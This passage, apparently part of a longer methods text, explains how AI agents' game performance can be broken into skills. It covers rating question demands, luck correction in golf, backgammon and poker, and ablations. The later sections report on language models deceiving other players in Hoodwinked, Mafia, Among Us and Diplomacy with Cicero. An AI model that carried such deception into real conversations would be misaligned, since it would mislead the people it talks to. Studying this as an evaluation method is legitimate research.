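Rating individual questions gives far more variation than rating whole games, because a game has only one set of demand ratings for thousands of matches. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* published in April 2026, rates questions with a method called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). It rates 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 kinds of demand. Eleven are cognitive, such as logical reasoning and modeling other minds, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it.

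The method requires 289,944 ratings, too many for people to make in practice, so GPT-4o made them using written rubrics with worked examples for each level from 0 to 5 and above. On a sample, its ratings had an average agreement of 0.86 with the consensus of five people, where 1 is perfect agreement.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher. They fit an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate at each demand level, and the ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of 3,785 questions correctly on the scale for knowledge of the natural sciences, where its ability is 4.3. Repeating each of the 699 questions at the highest level 500 times would lower its success rate to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. Adding other models to the comparison wouldn't change the ability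 either, whereas every Game Arena profile depends on the pool of models.

Some of the abilities vary separately, as we would expect of component skills. Knowledge depends mainly on a model's size, while training models to reason step by step improves logical and quantitative reasoning and, more surprisingly, the modeling of other minds, though only about 300 questions support that last result. The selection of questions doesn't fully isolate a skill, because a question at level 4 for logic may also be at level 4 for several other demands. Abilities above 5 are extrapolations that depend partly on the assumption, built into the fit, that success falls to zero at level 20.

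The spacing of the levels is approximate too. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) explains that the original version relied on a rule of thumb:

level = log_B(√B/p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would succeed, and each step up the scale divides that share by B. If B were 10, about 32% of people would succeed at level 1 and 3% at level 2. But nobody had calibrated the rubrics against real success rates, so a 4 for logic and a 4 for social reasoning weren't necessarily equally hard for people. The 2026 work estimates those rates from human test results and adjusts the levels to match. Without a correction like this, it is risky to say a model is better at one skill than another.

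### Do good predictions validate the skills?

ADeLe's strongest evidence is its ability to predict which questions a model will get right. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* compares three predictors, trained separately for each of 15 language models. One uses only the demand ratings and the chance of guessing the answer. Another uses a numerical summary of the question's words, and the third is a language model fine-tuned on the full text. The scores below are the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is guessing:

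| Test questions | Demand ratings | Word summary | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks seen in training | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| From unseen tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

On new benchmarks, the predictor based on demand ratings scored 0.75, and the other two methods fell much further. The demand ratings therefore capture something that carries over to unfamiliar questions. Training that predictor took four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics card for the fine-tuned model.

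But this doesn't show that the 18 demands correspond to 18 skills, because the six most informative demands alone predicted about as well. The researchers also expected much of the predictability to come from question length, unusualness and guessability, which aren't cognitive abilities. A predictor could score well mostly by recognizing hard questions.

The ADeLe Team argues more broadly for choosing the skills in advance. It says factor analysis works for people because the structure of human abilities is stable and psychologists spent decades assembling varied tests. AI developers, however, replace their models every few months, and the available benchmarks cover a narrow range. The team blames these two problems for the conflicting results of earlier studies, which found one, two or three factors. It also argues that so few underlying abilities are unlikely to explain how uneven current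 models' abilities are. Item response theory has a related weakness, since its scale shifts whenever the models or benchmarks change.

The objection about changing populations is a good one, but some of the disagreement comes from the choice of rotation. Unevenness is also compatible with few factors, because each benchmark can have its own unique part. The team concedes that the initial list of skills matters little, as long as analysts then build predictive models and select the relevant dimensions. If quite different lists predict about equally well, good predictions can't show that any one of them is correct.

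The ratings are better supported as a description of benchmarks. The ADeLe Team compared the skills that 14 benchmarks are meant to measure with those they appear to measure. Nine benchmarks had no overlap between the two, and the highest overlap was 40%, for SciBench.

### Games designed to vary

Researchers can also generate games whose demands differ by design, instead of rating existing ones. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) wrote software that generates two-player betting games with hidden cards. They chose 50 of 2,000 playable games to be as different from each other as possible. Nine models played in April and May 2026 and three more joined in September, for a total of 40,412 matches.

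Nobody rated these games. Computer simulations with simple players measured each one on five axes:

- **State space:** how many distinct situations a player can face.
- **Temporal contingency:** how much the best action depends on how the rest of the deal unfolds.
- **Opponent dependence:** how much the best action depends on who the opponent is.
- **Private information:** how much a player gains by planning around its own cards.
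- **Precision:** how much a small departure from the best action costs.

No two axes correlate above 0.50, compared with 0.92 for planning and tactics on Game Arena. This makes it possible to replace the weighted average with a regression:

strength of model m on game g = average strength of m + Σₐ slope(m, a) × z(g, a) + remainder

Here z(g, a) is how many standard deviations game g lies above the average on axis a. Each slope estimates how the model's advantage changes along one axis while the others stay fixed, so a win in a game that is high on two axes doesn't automatically count towards both. Gemma-4-31b, for example, gains 0.19 chips per game for each standard deviation increase in private information. Game Arena couldn't easily use this method, because fitting six slopes and an average to ten games would leave almost no data to check the fit.

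Even with 50 games, most of the profile is hard to distinguish from noise. Only 11 of the 60 slopes were statistically significant, and six of those were for temporal contingency. A factor analysis of the same results found one main factor, which explained 38% of the variance. Games with high temporal contingency and large state spaces tended to score highest on this factor, and the higher a game scored, the more the stronger models gained and the weaker ones lost. This suggests that the profiles largely reflect a wider gap between strong and weak models on hard games. The five axes together explained only about a third of the variation between games for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.4.

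Each axis describes a property of games, so a model's high slope on an axis does not by itself show that the model has a particular skill. To connect slopes to skills, Shadarevian and colleagues had a language model score 9,778 written traces of the models' reasoning. Deeper planning was associated with higher winnings, and the benefit was 0.93 chips larger per point on the judge's scale in the third of games with the most temporal contingency. Reasoning about hidden cards showed a similar pattern in games where private information mattered most. These results are correlational, since the study did not vary how much the models planned, but they fit the interpretation of those two axes.

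Reasoning about the opponent showed no such pattern. Each match was a single deal against an unidentified opponent, and the models had no information from earlier deals, so they had little chance to learn how anyone played. The best move in a game can depend heavily on the opponent even when the match format gives a model no opportunity to show that it can reason about opponents.

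## Crediting a result to individual decisions

A skill profile describes how an agent performs across many games. Analysts can also break down the result of a single game by estimating the agent's chance of winning at every moment and seeing which events raised or lowered it.

Write W₀ for the agent's estimated chance of winning at the start and Wₜ for its chance after step t. After the last step, T, the chance is 1 if the agent has won and 0 if it has lost. Then:

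result = W₀ + (W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + … + (W_T − W_T₋₁)

Every estimate before the last is added once and subtracted once, so these estimates cancel and the equation holds exactly, even if they are poor. The analyst can then group the changes by type of event, such as the agent's moves, its messages, other players' moves and luck.

### A five-step game

Suppose that four equally good players compete on a map, and that an analyst estimates one agent's chance of winning from the board alone:

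| Step | Event | Chance afterwards | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 25% | |
| 1 | The agent persuades a neighbour not to guard their shared border | 25% | 0 |
| 2 | A random storm sinks one of the agent's fleets | 15% | −10 |
| 3 | The agent crosses the unguarded border | 45% | +30 |
| 4 | A rival leaves its capital undefended | 60% | +15 |
| 5 | The agent captures the capital and wins | 100% | +40 |

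The agent's moves contributed 70 points, its messages 0, the rival's mistake 15 and luck −10. Together with the starting 25, these make 100.

Averaging over many games splits a win rate in the same way. If the agent wins 40% of these games, 15 points more than its starting chance of 25%, perhaps 12 of those points come from its moves, 1 from its messages and 2 from rivals' mistakes. If the estimates are accurate, luck averages about zero. The sum has to use probabilities rather than logits, because the logit of a certain win is infinite.

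The 0 for messages looks wrong, since the agent could cross the border so easily only because of its conversation with the neighbour. But the conversation didn't change the board, so the estimate stayed at 25% and the later move got all the credit. An estimate that accounted for the neighbour's promise might rise to 40% after step 1, fall to 30% after step 2 and reach 45% after step 3. Messages would then contribute 15 points and moves 55. Both splits add up exactly, so adding up is no evidence that a split credits the right decisions.

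A small contribution doesn't necessarily mean a weak skill. An agent that reaches a 99% chance of winning early on can gain at most one more percentage point, however well it plays the rest of the game.

### Strokes gained in golf

Broadie (2012), in *Assessing Golfer Performance on the PGA TOUR*, applied this method to more than eight million shots by professional golfers. Instead of a chance of winning, it uses the average number of strokes that a professional needs to finish the hole from a given position:

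strokes gained = average before the shot − average after the shot − 1

The 1 is the stroke that the golfer has just used. In one of Broadie's examples, two golfers play a hole that takes 3.2 strokes on average:

| | Golfer A | Golfer B |
|---|---|---|
| First shot | Reaches the green: 3.2 − 1.8 − 1 = +0.4 | Misses the green: 3.2 − 2.6 − 1 = −0.4 |
| Second shot | Putt stops an inch short: 1.8 − 1 − 1 = −0.2 | Chip stops close to the hole: 2.6 − 1.1 − 1 = +0.5 |
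| Third shot | Taps in: 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 | Holes the putt: 1.1 − 0 − 1 = +0.1 |
| Total | +0.2 | +0.2 |

Both golfers take three strokes, but A gains from the long shot and B from the short ones.

From 2003 to 2010, Tiger Woods beat an average field by 3.20 strokes per round. Broadie attributes 2.08 of those strokes, about two-thirds, to shots from more than 100 yards from the hole, 0.70 to putting and 0.42 to other shots from within 100 yards. Another leading professional had said that Woods was the best golfer mainly because he was the best putter. Woods deserved his reputation for putting, ranking third of 299 golfers, but his long game contributed more to his advantage.

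Golf has a problem similar to the one with the neighbour's promise. If a golfer's first shot ends up behind a tree, the second may have to go sideways. Comparing the second shot with an average based only on distance and type of grass would assign the loss to that shot, because it gained so little ground. Broadie therefore calculated a separate average for these recovery shots, which assigns the loss to the shot that caused the trouble. The database didn't label recovery shots, so Broadie had to infer which shots they were by looking for ones that went an unusually short distance or well off line.

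A component can also be exact but weak evidence of a golfer's skill. *Putting Skill as Nearly Indistinguishable from Noise* (Brill and Wyner, 2025) studied 553 golfer-seasons, each covering one player in one year. Allowing for about 5% false positives, 228 stood out from the average in driving, 49 in approach play and only 3 in putting. Brill and Wyner still estimate a gap of 3.1 strokes per tournament between very good and very poor putters, and their test is strict because it uses estimates already pulled towards the average. But if a full season of putts rarely distinguishes a golfer from the average, a few dozen games may be very weak evidence of an agent's smaller skills.

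### Errors and luck in backgammon

Golf analysts compare each shot with an average one, whereas backgammon programs compare each decision with the best one available. Zare (2000), in *A Measure of Luck*, explains how to split a single turn. A player's equity is the expected result, where a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. Suppose a player has an equity of 0.3, rolls dice that allow a play worth 0.5, and chooses a play worth 0.4. The luck is +0.2 and the error is 0.1. Over a game that starts even, this gives:

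result = net luck + opponent's errors − player's errors

If a player gives up 0.2 through errors, the opponent gives up 0.5 and the player wins, the player's net luck must have been +0.7.

The choice of reference player can change who gets the credit. In the five-step game, the estimate before the last move was 60% because an average player might have missed the chance to take the capital. If the analyst assumed perfect play from that point on, the estimate would have reached 100% as soon as the rival left the capital undefended. The rival's mistake would then account for 55 points instead of 15, and the agent's winning move would account for none.

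According to the *Overall rating* page of its manual, the free program GNU Backgammon adds up checker errors, which are poor moves of the pieces, and cube errors, which are poor decisions about doubling the stakes. It then divides the total by the number of non-trivial decisions to get an error rate.

Error rates can be misleading, because the total errors add up to the result and the rates don't. In one of Zare's examples, a player makes an error of 0.03 and then has three forced moves, for a rate of 0.03 per unforced move. In another line of play, the player makes no error on the first move but errors of 0.02 on each of the next three. The rate over those four unforced moves is only 0.015, but the player loses 0.06 in equity, twice as much as in the first case.

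Error counts also favor the program that does the analysis, since it scores its own choices as perfect. The GNU Backgammon manual warns that if a version that doesn't look ahead analyzes its match against a stronger version that does, the analysis will rate the weaker version as the favorite. The same could happen if a language model estimated the winning chances in a game it had played.

A fairer method is to measure only the luck and subtract it from the result. The luck of a roll is the estimated equity after it minus the average estimated equity over all possible rolls. This difference averages zero even if the estimates are poor, so subtracting it doesn't favor either player in the long run.

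In another article, Zare (2000) tried this on one match, which the program Jellyfish won against the program Snowie. Jellyfish's luck came to +0.865, leaving +0.135 for skill, or about 7 percentage points of winning chance. An error count by Snowie instead made Snowie the better player by 0.8 points. Zare thought the error count was probably closer to the truth in this case, because the luck-adjusted figure is very noisy for a single match. Over many matches the noise would average out, but the bias in the error count would remain. However, the luck adjustment gives only one figure for overall skill, so splitting it between checker play and cube decisions still requires error estimates.

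### Removing luck from poker results

In poker, a player's own choices also involve luck. Good players randomize, sometimes bluffing with a hand and sometimes folding the same hand, so that opponents can't predict them. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that removes this luck as well as the luck of the cards, provided the analyst knows the probabilities with which the agent chooses its actions.

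Suppose an agent bluffs with a certain hand 30% of the time and folds otherwise, and that bluffing is worth 2 chips on average and folding 0. Its strategy is then worth 0.6 chips on average. When the agent bluffs, AIVAT subtracts 1.4 chips from its result, and when it folds, AIVAT adds 0.6. These corrections average zero even if the values of 2 and 0 are wrong, so AIVAT gives the right answer on average. More accurate values remove more noise. AIVAT also averages over the private cards the agent could have held.

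In simulated two-player games of no-limit hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation of the results by about 68%, so an evaluation would need only about a tenth as many hands. However, AIVAT measures the agent's strategy as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the agent gains more from its bluffs or its calls.

The correction can reverse the apparent result of a match. The poker program Pluribus played 10,000 hands against professionals in 2019. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) reports that, before correction, Pluribus lost 70 thousandths of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand, with a standard error of 88. After correction with AIVAT, the estimate was a win of 48 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 25.

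Kim and Sandholm accept that result, but they show that the method can be abused if analysts choose the values after seeing the hands. With one set of values, all 14 players appeared to win more than two big blinds per hand, which is impossible because one player's gain is another's loss. With other sets, they could "prove" that each player had won and also that each had lost. Analysts should therefore fix the values before seeing the hands.

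### Estimating the chance of winning in Civilization

For games without a reliable estimate of the chance of winning, researchers can train a model to predict the winner. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CivBench*, did this for Civilization V, where players develop empires over hundreds of turns and can win through conquest, science, culture or diplomacy. Seven language models played in 307 eight-player games. They set the overall strategy, and the game's built-in AI carried it out. The researchers trained seven estimators on these and other games to predict each player's chance of victory at every turn, and checked them in three ways:

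| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive validity | Do the estimates predict who wins? | The chosen estimator scored 0.865, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect; in-game score alone gave 0.825 |
| Construct validity | Do the estimates depend on sensible features? | Growth, score and influence mattered, but military features had little effect |
| Convergent validity | Do different estimators agree? | Their ratings of the players had an average rank correlation of 0.925 |

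The predictions are fairly good and improve as a game goes on. The agreement between estimators is weaker evidence, because most of them used nearly the same features and all learned from the same games, so they could share mistakes.

Military features had little effect even in games that ended in conquest. Chen and colleagues suggest that the score already reflects military strength, and that a snapshot of a single turn can't show how a war is developing. A good decision to attack might therefore get no credit until much later, when cities begin to fall.

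CivBench measures how strong each player's position was by averaging the player's estimated chances over the game, with more weight on later turns, rather than adding up the changes in these estimates. In 146 of 551 games, the researchers had to adjust the averages so that the eventual winner came first, although this had little effect on the overall ratings. A sum of changes wouldn't need this adjustment because it always ends at the actual result.

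Most switches to a different type of victory came when a model's estimated chance of winning was well below 12.5%, the chance each of eight equal players would have. It would be hard to say how much any one switch raised or lowered that chance, because the built-in AI and the seven other players also act before the next estimate.

### Scoring the reasoning behind a move

The analyst has to choose how to sort decisions into skills. Crossing the unguarded border could be credited to tactics or to correctly judging that the neighbour would keep its promise. Moving Broadie's boundary between the long and short game from 100 yards to 150 would change both totals but not their sum. A single move can also depend on several skills, and the change in the chance of winning doesn't show how much each contributed.

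One way to analyze a move is to check the reasoning that led to it. *GAMEBoT* (Lin, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) had 17 language models play each other at eight games and answer two or three questions before each move. In Connect Four, for example, a model had to say whether it or its opponent could win immediately. Software checked the answers, giving each model a score for its reasoning steps as well as one for its results.

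The two scores usually rank models the same way. In the published tables, when two models differ on both scores within a game, the one with the better step score has the worse results in about 23% of cases, compared with about 50% if the scores were unrelated. The figure is 38% for Texas hold'em, where luck and a few large bets matter more, and 9% when scores are averaged over all eight games.

Some of the disagreements between step scores and results have specific explanations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best step score in Pong, a simple table tennis game, but only moderate results. It predicted the ball's path accurately but kept trying to center its paddle on the ball. The controls were too coarse for this, so the paddle moved back and forth and sometimes missed. LLaMA 3.1 70B had a fairly good step score in hold'em but below-average results, because it tended to bet heavily when it overestimated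 its hand and lose all its chips.

The questions may also fail to test the reasoning that matters. In one Othello question, models had to find a particular kind of strong edge position. No model scored above 0.05 out of 1, yet some won far more games than others, so something else must explain the difference.

A model can also get a low step score because it reports its intermediate answers poorly. In a later test on Connect Four, DeepSeek-R1 beat Gemini 2.0 Pro by 7 to 3 and tied 8 to 8 with o1-preview. Yet its step score was 0.18, compared with 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Pro and 0.85 for o1-preview. DeepSeek-R1 often reconsidered its reasoning at length and then failed to give its intermediate answers in the required form.

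## Removing or replacing a component

Scoring an agent's reasoning shows which steps it gets right, but not how much those steps affect the result. Researchers can test this directly with an ablation, in which they make two versions of an agent that differ in one component, have both play the same opponents and compare the results. The second version can lack the component or have a weaker, stronger or random one in its place. Researchers can also ablate the game, for example by banning discussion for every player.

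### Reliance, quality and reward

Suppose that an agent wins 42% of its games in a contest of alliances, and that researchers also test three altered versions:

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| The agent with its own messages | 42% |
| Messages blocked | 30% |
| Messages blocked, after retraining for silent play | 40% |
| Messages from an expert negotiator | 60% |

Blocking messages lowers the agent's win rate by 12 percentage points, which measures how much it relies on them. Replacing its messages with an expert's would raise its win rate by 18 points, so its own are not very good. Good communication matters a lot in this game, since the win rate is 20 points higher with an expert's messages than with well-practised play without messages.

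Many ablations include only the first two rows. A drop of 12 points could then mean that the agent sends excellent messages in a game where they matter little, or mediocre messages in a game where they matter a lot. It could also mean that the silenced agent keeps planning joint attacks that it can no longer arrange.

### Shapley values

Shapley values divide a gain among interacting components. A component's Shapley value is its marginal contribution, averaged over all the orders in which researchers could add the components.

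In the earlier example of tactics and communication, the agent won 10% of its games with neither skill, 20% with communication alone, 40% with tactics alone and 80% with both. Communication adds 10 percentage points if it comes first and 40 if it comes after tactics, so its Shapley value is the average, 25 points. Tactics adds 30 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes after communication, so its value is 45 points. The two values add up to 70 points, the whole gain from having both skills.

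The average hides the interaction. These three agents have the same Shapley values:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither skill | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Communication only | 20% | 35% | 50% |
| Tactics only | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Both | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Shapley value of communication | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Loss if the full agent can't communicate | 40 points | 25 points | 10 points |

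The last row is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know whether the full agent could do without its messages. No version of agent 1 or agent 3 gains or loses exactly 25 points from communication.

### Cicero against copies of itself

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, has a planner that chooses moves in Diplomacy and a language model that writes messages to suit them. It scored more than twice the human average in an online league, but that result doesn't measure how much the messages helped. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested this in 180 games where copies of Cicero played all seven powers. In each game, only three randomly chosen copies could send messages. In 60 games they wrote freely, in another 60 only their messages about moves got through, and in the last 60 the software sent random messages from old games instead.

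Messages about moves, the best of these conditions, gave a talker 0.2 more supply centers than random messages did (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France gave 2.8 more (2.0 to 3.6) than playing Russia, whose results were about average. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that tactics drive Cicero's performance. The small effect of language supports this, but the comparison with France does not, because a starting position isn't a skill. The games also included no version of Cicero with weaker tactics for comparison.

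The interval is also consistent with a useful effect. The seven players share 34 centers, an average of 4.9 each, so a gain of 0.9 would be nearly a fifth of the average score.

There are several reasons to think that self-play understates what talk is worth against people. Each talker could negotiate with only two of the other six players. If one talker gained a center by misleading another, the gain and the loss would cancel in the average. The copies also share a planner, so each may be able to anticipate the others' moves without asking. And Cicero is a difficult audience, as the success rates of attempts at persuasion show in the games with people that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran next:

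| | Persuading a human | Persuading Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by humans | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Attempts by Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

Humans were about twice as persuasive as Cicero when the listener was human, but only slightly more persuasive when the listener was Cicero. Games among copies of Cicero would therefore show little of the difference between good and poor negotiators.

But self-play doesn't always hide the effect of talk. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of language-model agents could cooperate or defect. Allowing public messages raised average cooperation from 59% to 92%. The effect depended heavily on the model. Grok's cooperation rate rose from 4.5% to 95%, while Qwen's reached only 62% even with every channel open.

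### Cicero against people

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games with people. It had more chances to win because each game had only two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the other seats, 99 of 168 in total. If all players had been equally good, a copy of Cicero would have won about 14 games. Per seat, Cicero won 20% of the time and humans at most 6%, so Cicero was clearly the stronger player.

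To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues had the human players enter their planned moves before each round of talks, and took Cicero's plans from its internal records. They counted an attempt as successful if a player made a suggested move that wasn't in the original plan. Software extracted the suggestions from the messages, and was right in 81% of the cases it identified as persuasion.

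Cicero's success rate of 10.9% may reflect players' distrust of the bot as well as poor arguments. Players knew that a bot was taking part and could usually identify it by the end of a game. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other humans, although Cicero seems to have broken commitments less often. The software found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to humans and 1.5% of humans' messages to each other, but only about half of its detections were right.

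These rates measure how well Cicero persuades, not how much it relies on persuasion. Measuring reliance would require restricting Cicero's messages in games against people. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned five to ten such games, in which Cicero could discuss only moves, but that would probably have been too few. Even if Cicero had won only six of ten, a difference that large from its 20 wins in 24 would arise by chance about 19% of the time.

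An experiment with a simpler game suggests that talk with people can matter a great deal. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with GPT-5.2. In each round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, but both players earn more if they cooperate than if they both defect. People cooperated in 49% of rounds without chat and in 84% when they could chat once before the first round. But Diplomacy players compete for the same centers, so they have less reason to trust each other. Removing chat also silenced the people as well as the AI, so the difference includes the effect of the people's own messages.

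### Banning discussion in a murder mystery

In *Hoodwinked*, O'Gara (2023) removed a component from the game instead of from the agent. The players look for a key to escape from a house while one of them, the killer, tries to murder the rest. After each murder, the survivors normally make one statement each and then vote on whom to banish. O'Gara removed the statements from some games.

When GPT-3.5 played every role, players banished the killer in 32% of 100 games without discussion and 43% of 100 games with it. With GPT-3 Curie, an older and weaker model, the figures were 33% and 55%. The increase with Curie is probably not due to chance, but the increase with GPT-3.5 could be.

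Discussion had opposite effects on different players. Those who hadn't seen the murder became about 22 percentage points more likely to vote for the killer, presumably because witnesses told them what had happened. But the accuracy of Curie's witnesses fell from 82% to 70%. (GPT-3.5's witnesses always voted correctly.) Comparing games with and without discussion gives only the net effect, so discussion would have seemed not to matter if the two effects had cancelled out.

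O'Gara attributes the witnesses' mistakes to deception by the killer. The extra text might also have caused them, since a weak model can lose track of what it saw in a longer prompt. Replacing the killer's statement with an irrelevant one of the same length would help distinguish these explanations.

### Did the stronger models win by persuasion?

O'Gara also varied the killer and the innocent players among four models, and recorded how often the killer was caught:

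| Innocent players | Killer: Ada | Killer: Curie | Killer: GPT-3.5 | Killer: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 32% | 48% | 14% | 25% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 68% | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 72% | 46% | 26% |

There are 24 ways to compare a more advanced killer with a less advanced one against the same innocent players. The more advanced killer did better in 18 of them, which O'Gara interprets as a sign that deception improves with general ability.

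But the advantage comes almost entirely from a difference between two generations of models, not from steady improvement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did better than the two GPT-3 models, Ada and Curie, in all 16 comparisons between them. In the other eight, which compare Ada with Curie or GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, the more advanced killer did better only twice and tied once.

O'Gara also argues that the stronger killers won through better persuasion rather than different actions. They committed about as many murders per game as the weaker ones (1.40 against 1.38), and a similar share of their murders had a witness (20% against 21%). Yet players who hadn't seen the murder were less likely to vote for the stronger killer in 19 of the 24 comparisons.

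The stronger killers did act differently, however, waiting longer before the first murder in 75% of the comparisons and letting more innocent players escape in 79%. These differences are about as consistent as the difference in votes. Waiting might itself help a killer, for example if the other players have moved around too much to work out who was near the victim.

A better test would be to ban discussion and see whether the stronger killers keep their advantage. O'Gara's games without discussion are only a rough version of this test, because they used the same model in every role. Curie and GPT-3.5 were caught about equally often in those games. Discussion raised the rate by 22 points for Curie and 11 for GPT-3.5, and the persuasion account predicts a smaller increase for GPT-3.5. But changing the killer's model also changed the voters' model, and the difference between the two increases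 is small enough to be chance, so persuasion is a plausible explanation but not an established one.

Another way to isolate persuasion is to fix the actions. Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, simplified the party game Mafia so that the killer always eliminates a villager and a detective always learns who the killer is. The killer and the detective then each try to convince the one remaining villager. Costa and Vicente played 14,000 games with ten models, in 140 combinations of models and roles, and fitted this formula:

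logit P(killer wins) = v × (m − d)

Here m is the killer's skill at deception, d is the detective's skill at disclosing the truth, and v is how strongly the villager responds to the difference, m − d. If m − d is −1, the killer wins 27% of games when v is 1. When v is 0, the killer wins 50%, because the villager in effect votes at random.

Larger models had no consistent advantage. Grok 3 Mini was the best villager and voted correctly 85.7% of the time, compared with 50.6% for Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the differences between detectives also reflect whether and when they chose to reveal information, more than their skill with words. GPT-5 Mini revealed what it knew in the first round of 99.8% of its games, while Llama 3.1 8B never revealed its role in 69.9% of its games.

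The formula predicted combinations that Costa and Vicente had left out of the fit with an average squared error of 0.0073, which is 76.6% lower than the error from guessing 50% every time. That is a weak standard, because killers won only 35.4% of all games. Guessing 35.4% every time would have given an error of about 0.0099, so the formula reduces the error by only about a quarter. (About 0.002 of the remaining error is sampling noise, which no formula could remove.)

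### Deception in Among Us

*Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) studied 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, in which impostors try to kill the crew without being voted out. Llama 3.2 played every role. A classifier labeled 91.2% of deceptive statements as equivocation (vague or evasive language) and 2.2% as outright falsehoods.

Deception was rarely associated with winning. Each additional equivocation left the odds of victory almost unchanged (an odds ratio of 1.00), and each falsehood multiplied them by 0.82, which was not statistically significant. The number of discussions also had little effect on who won.

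This study did not remove or replace anything, so it can't show that deception is useless. The agents equivocated more in games where players voted more people out. If impostors equivocate when they are in trouble, they will do it most in the games they are likely to lose, even if it helps a little each time. The study also compared games played by a single model, so it may not show much about whether a more skilful liar would win more often.

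An ablation could replace some of the impostors' statements with neutral ones, chosen at random, and compare the results.

### Memory and perception in puzzle games

Researchers who build a scaffold from separate modules can switch each one on or off. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments*, did this with two modules. The memory module supplies recent moves and asks the model to reflect on them, and the perception module describes the board in words. They tested six models in four games with neither module, either one or both, which gives a 2×2 table for each model and game. These are four of the 24, with average scores from three runs:

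| Model and game | Neither | Memory | Perception | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2048 | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2048 | 120.5 | 118.0 | 117.4 | 117.3 |
| o4-mini, Sokoban | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| o4-mini, Candy Crush | 110.7 | 202.3 | 32.0 | 487.3 |

In 2048, where players slide and merge numbered tiles, the memory module helps GPT-4o a lot but doesn't help Gemini. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, only the perception module helps o4-mini. Three other models scored zero at Sokoban under all conditions, so we can't tell from their results whether either module is useful.

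In the game 2048, random moves score 100.4. GPT-4o scored far below that without memory and slightly above it with memory. The simplest explanation is that memory stopped it from repeating invalid moves, a problem that Zhang and colleagues mention, though they take the gains as evidence that memory matters for long-term planning.

In Candy Crush, a tile-matching game, the Shapley value of perception for o4-mini is 103 points. This average is misleading because adding perception lowers the score by 79 points without memory and raises it by 285 with memory. The size of that gain is very uncertain, since each condition had only three runs and the standard deviation in the best condition was 198.

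The perception module can read the board directly from the game's software, so it replaces the model's own perception rather than improving it. The gain in Sokoban therefore measures how much poor perception was limiting the model's performance.

### Replacing parts of a workflow

*Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces components instead of removing them. Its method, ShapleyFlow, divides an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection, each of which can run on a different language model. It starts with a weak model, Llama 3 8B, in all four components and tests a stronger model in every combination of them. Four components give 2⁴, or 16, combinations, and ten would give 1,024.

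With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the stronger model, success on 250 algebra problems rose from 21.6% with no upgrades to 84.4% with all four. The published results for the 16 combinations give these effects, in percentage points:

| Component | Gain when upgraded first | Loss when downgraded from the full agent | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 37.2 | 42.8 | 39.8 |
| Reasoning | 16.4 | 19.6 | 17.7 |
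| Reflection | 0.0 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| Planning | −3.2 | 4.4 | 2.1 |

Better reflection adds 10.4 points when reasoning and action are already strong, perhaps because the agent then has something worth reflecting on. A developer who upgraded one component at a time from the weak agent would miss this and conclude that better reflection is useless. The effects of planning are small enough to be partly noise, since 3.2 points is only eight problems.

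The same components have very different values in other tasks. For Claude, upgrading action was worth 66.0 points in theorem proving and 7.1 in operating-system tasks, while upgrading reasoning was worth 5.7 points in theorem proving and 45.8 in operating-system tasks. Since the models are the same, these differences come from the tasks and how each task uses the components. In theorem proving, the action component writes the proof, so a strong model there may also do much of the reasoning. The labels describe steps in a workflow, and a step may use more than one skill.

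Shapley values also depend on the starting model. When Yang and colleagues started from GPT-3.5 Turbo in a robot-coordination task, the values changed, although 85% of the pairwise rankings between models stayed the same.

Yang and colleagues use these values to choose a model for each component. In mathematics, Doubao has the highest value for planning, Claude for reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo for action and GPT-4o mini for reflection. If the gains added up, this combination would solve 96% of the problems. It solved 83.8%, slightly fewer than the 86.6% solved when Qwen2.5 32B was used for all four components. Each value describes how well a model's component works alongside Llama's components and that model's own, so it may not predict how well components from four different models will work together.

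### How little ten games can show

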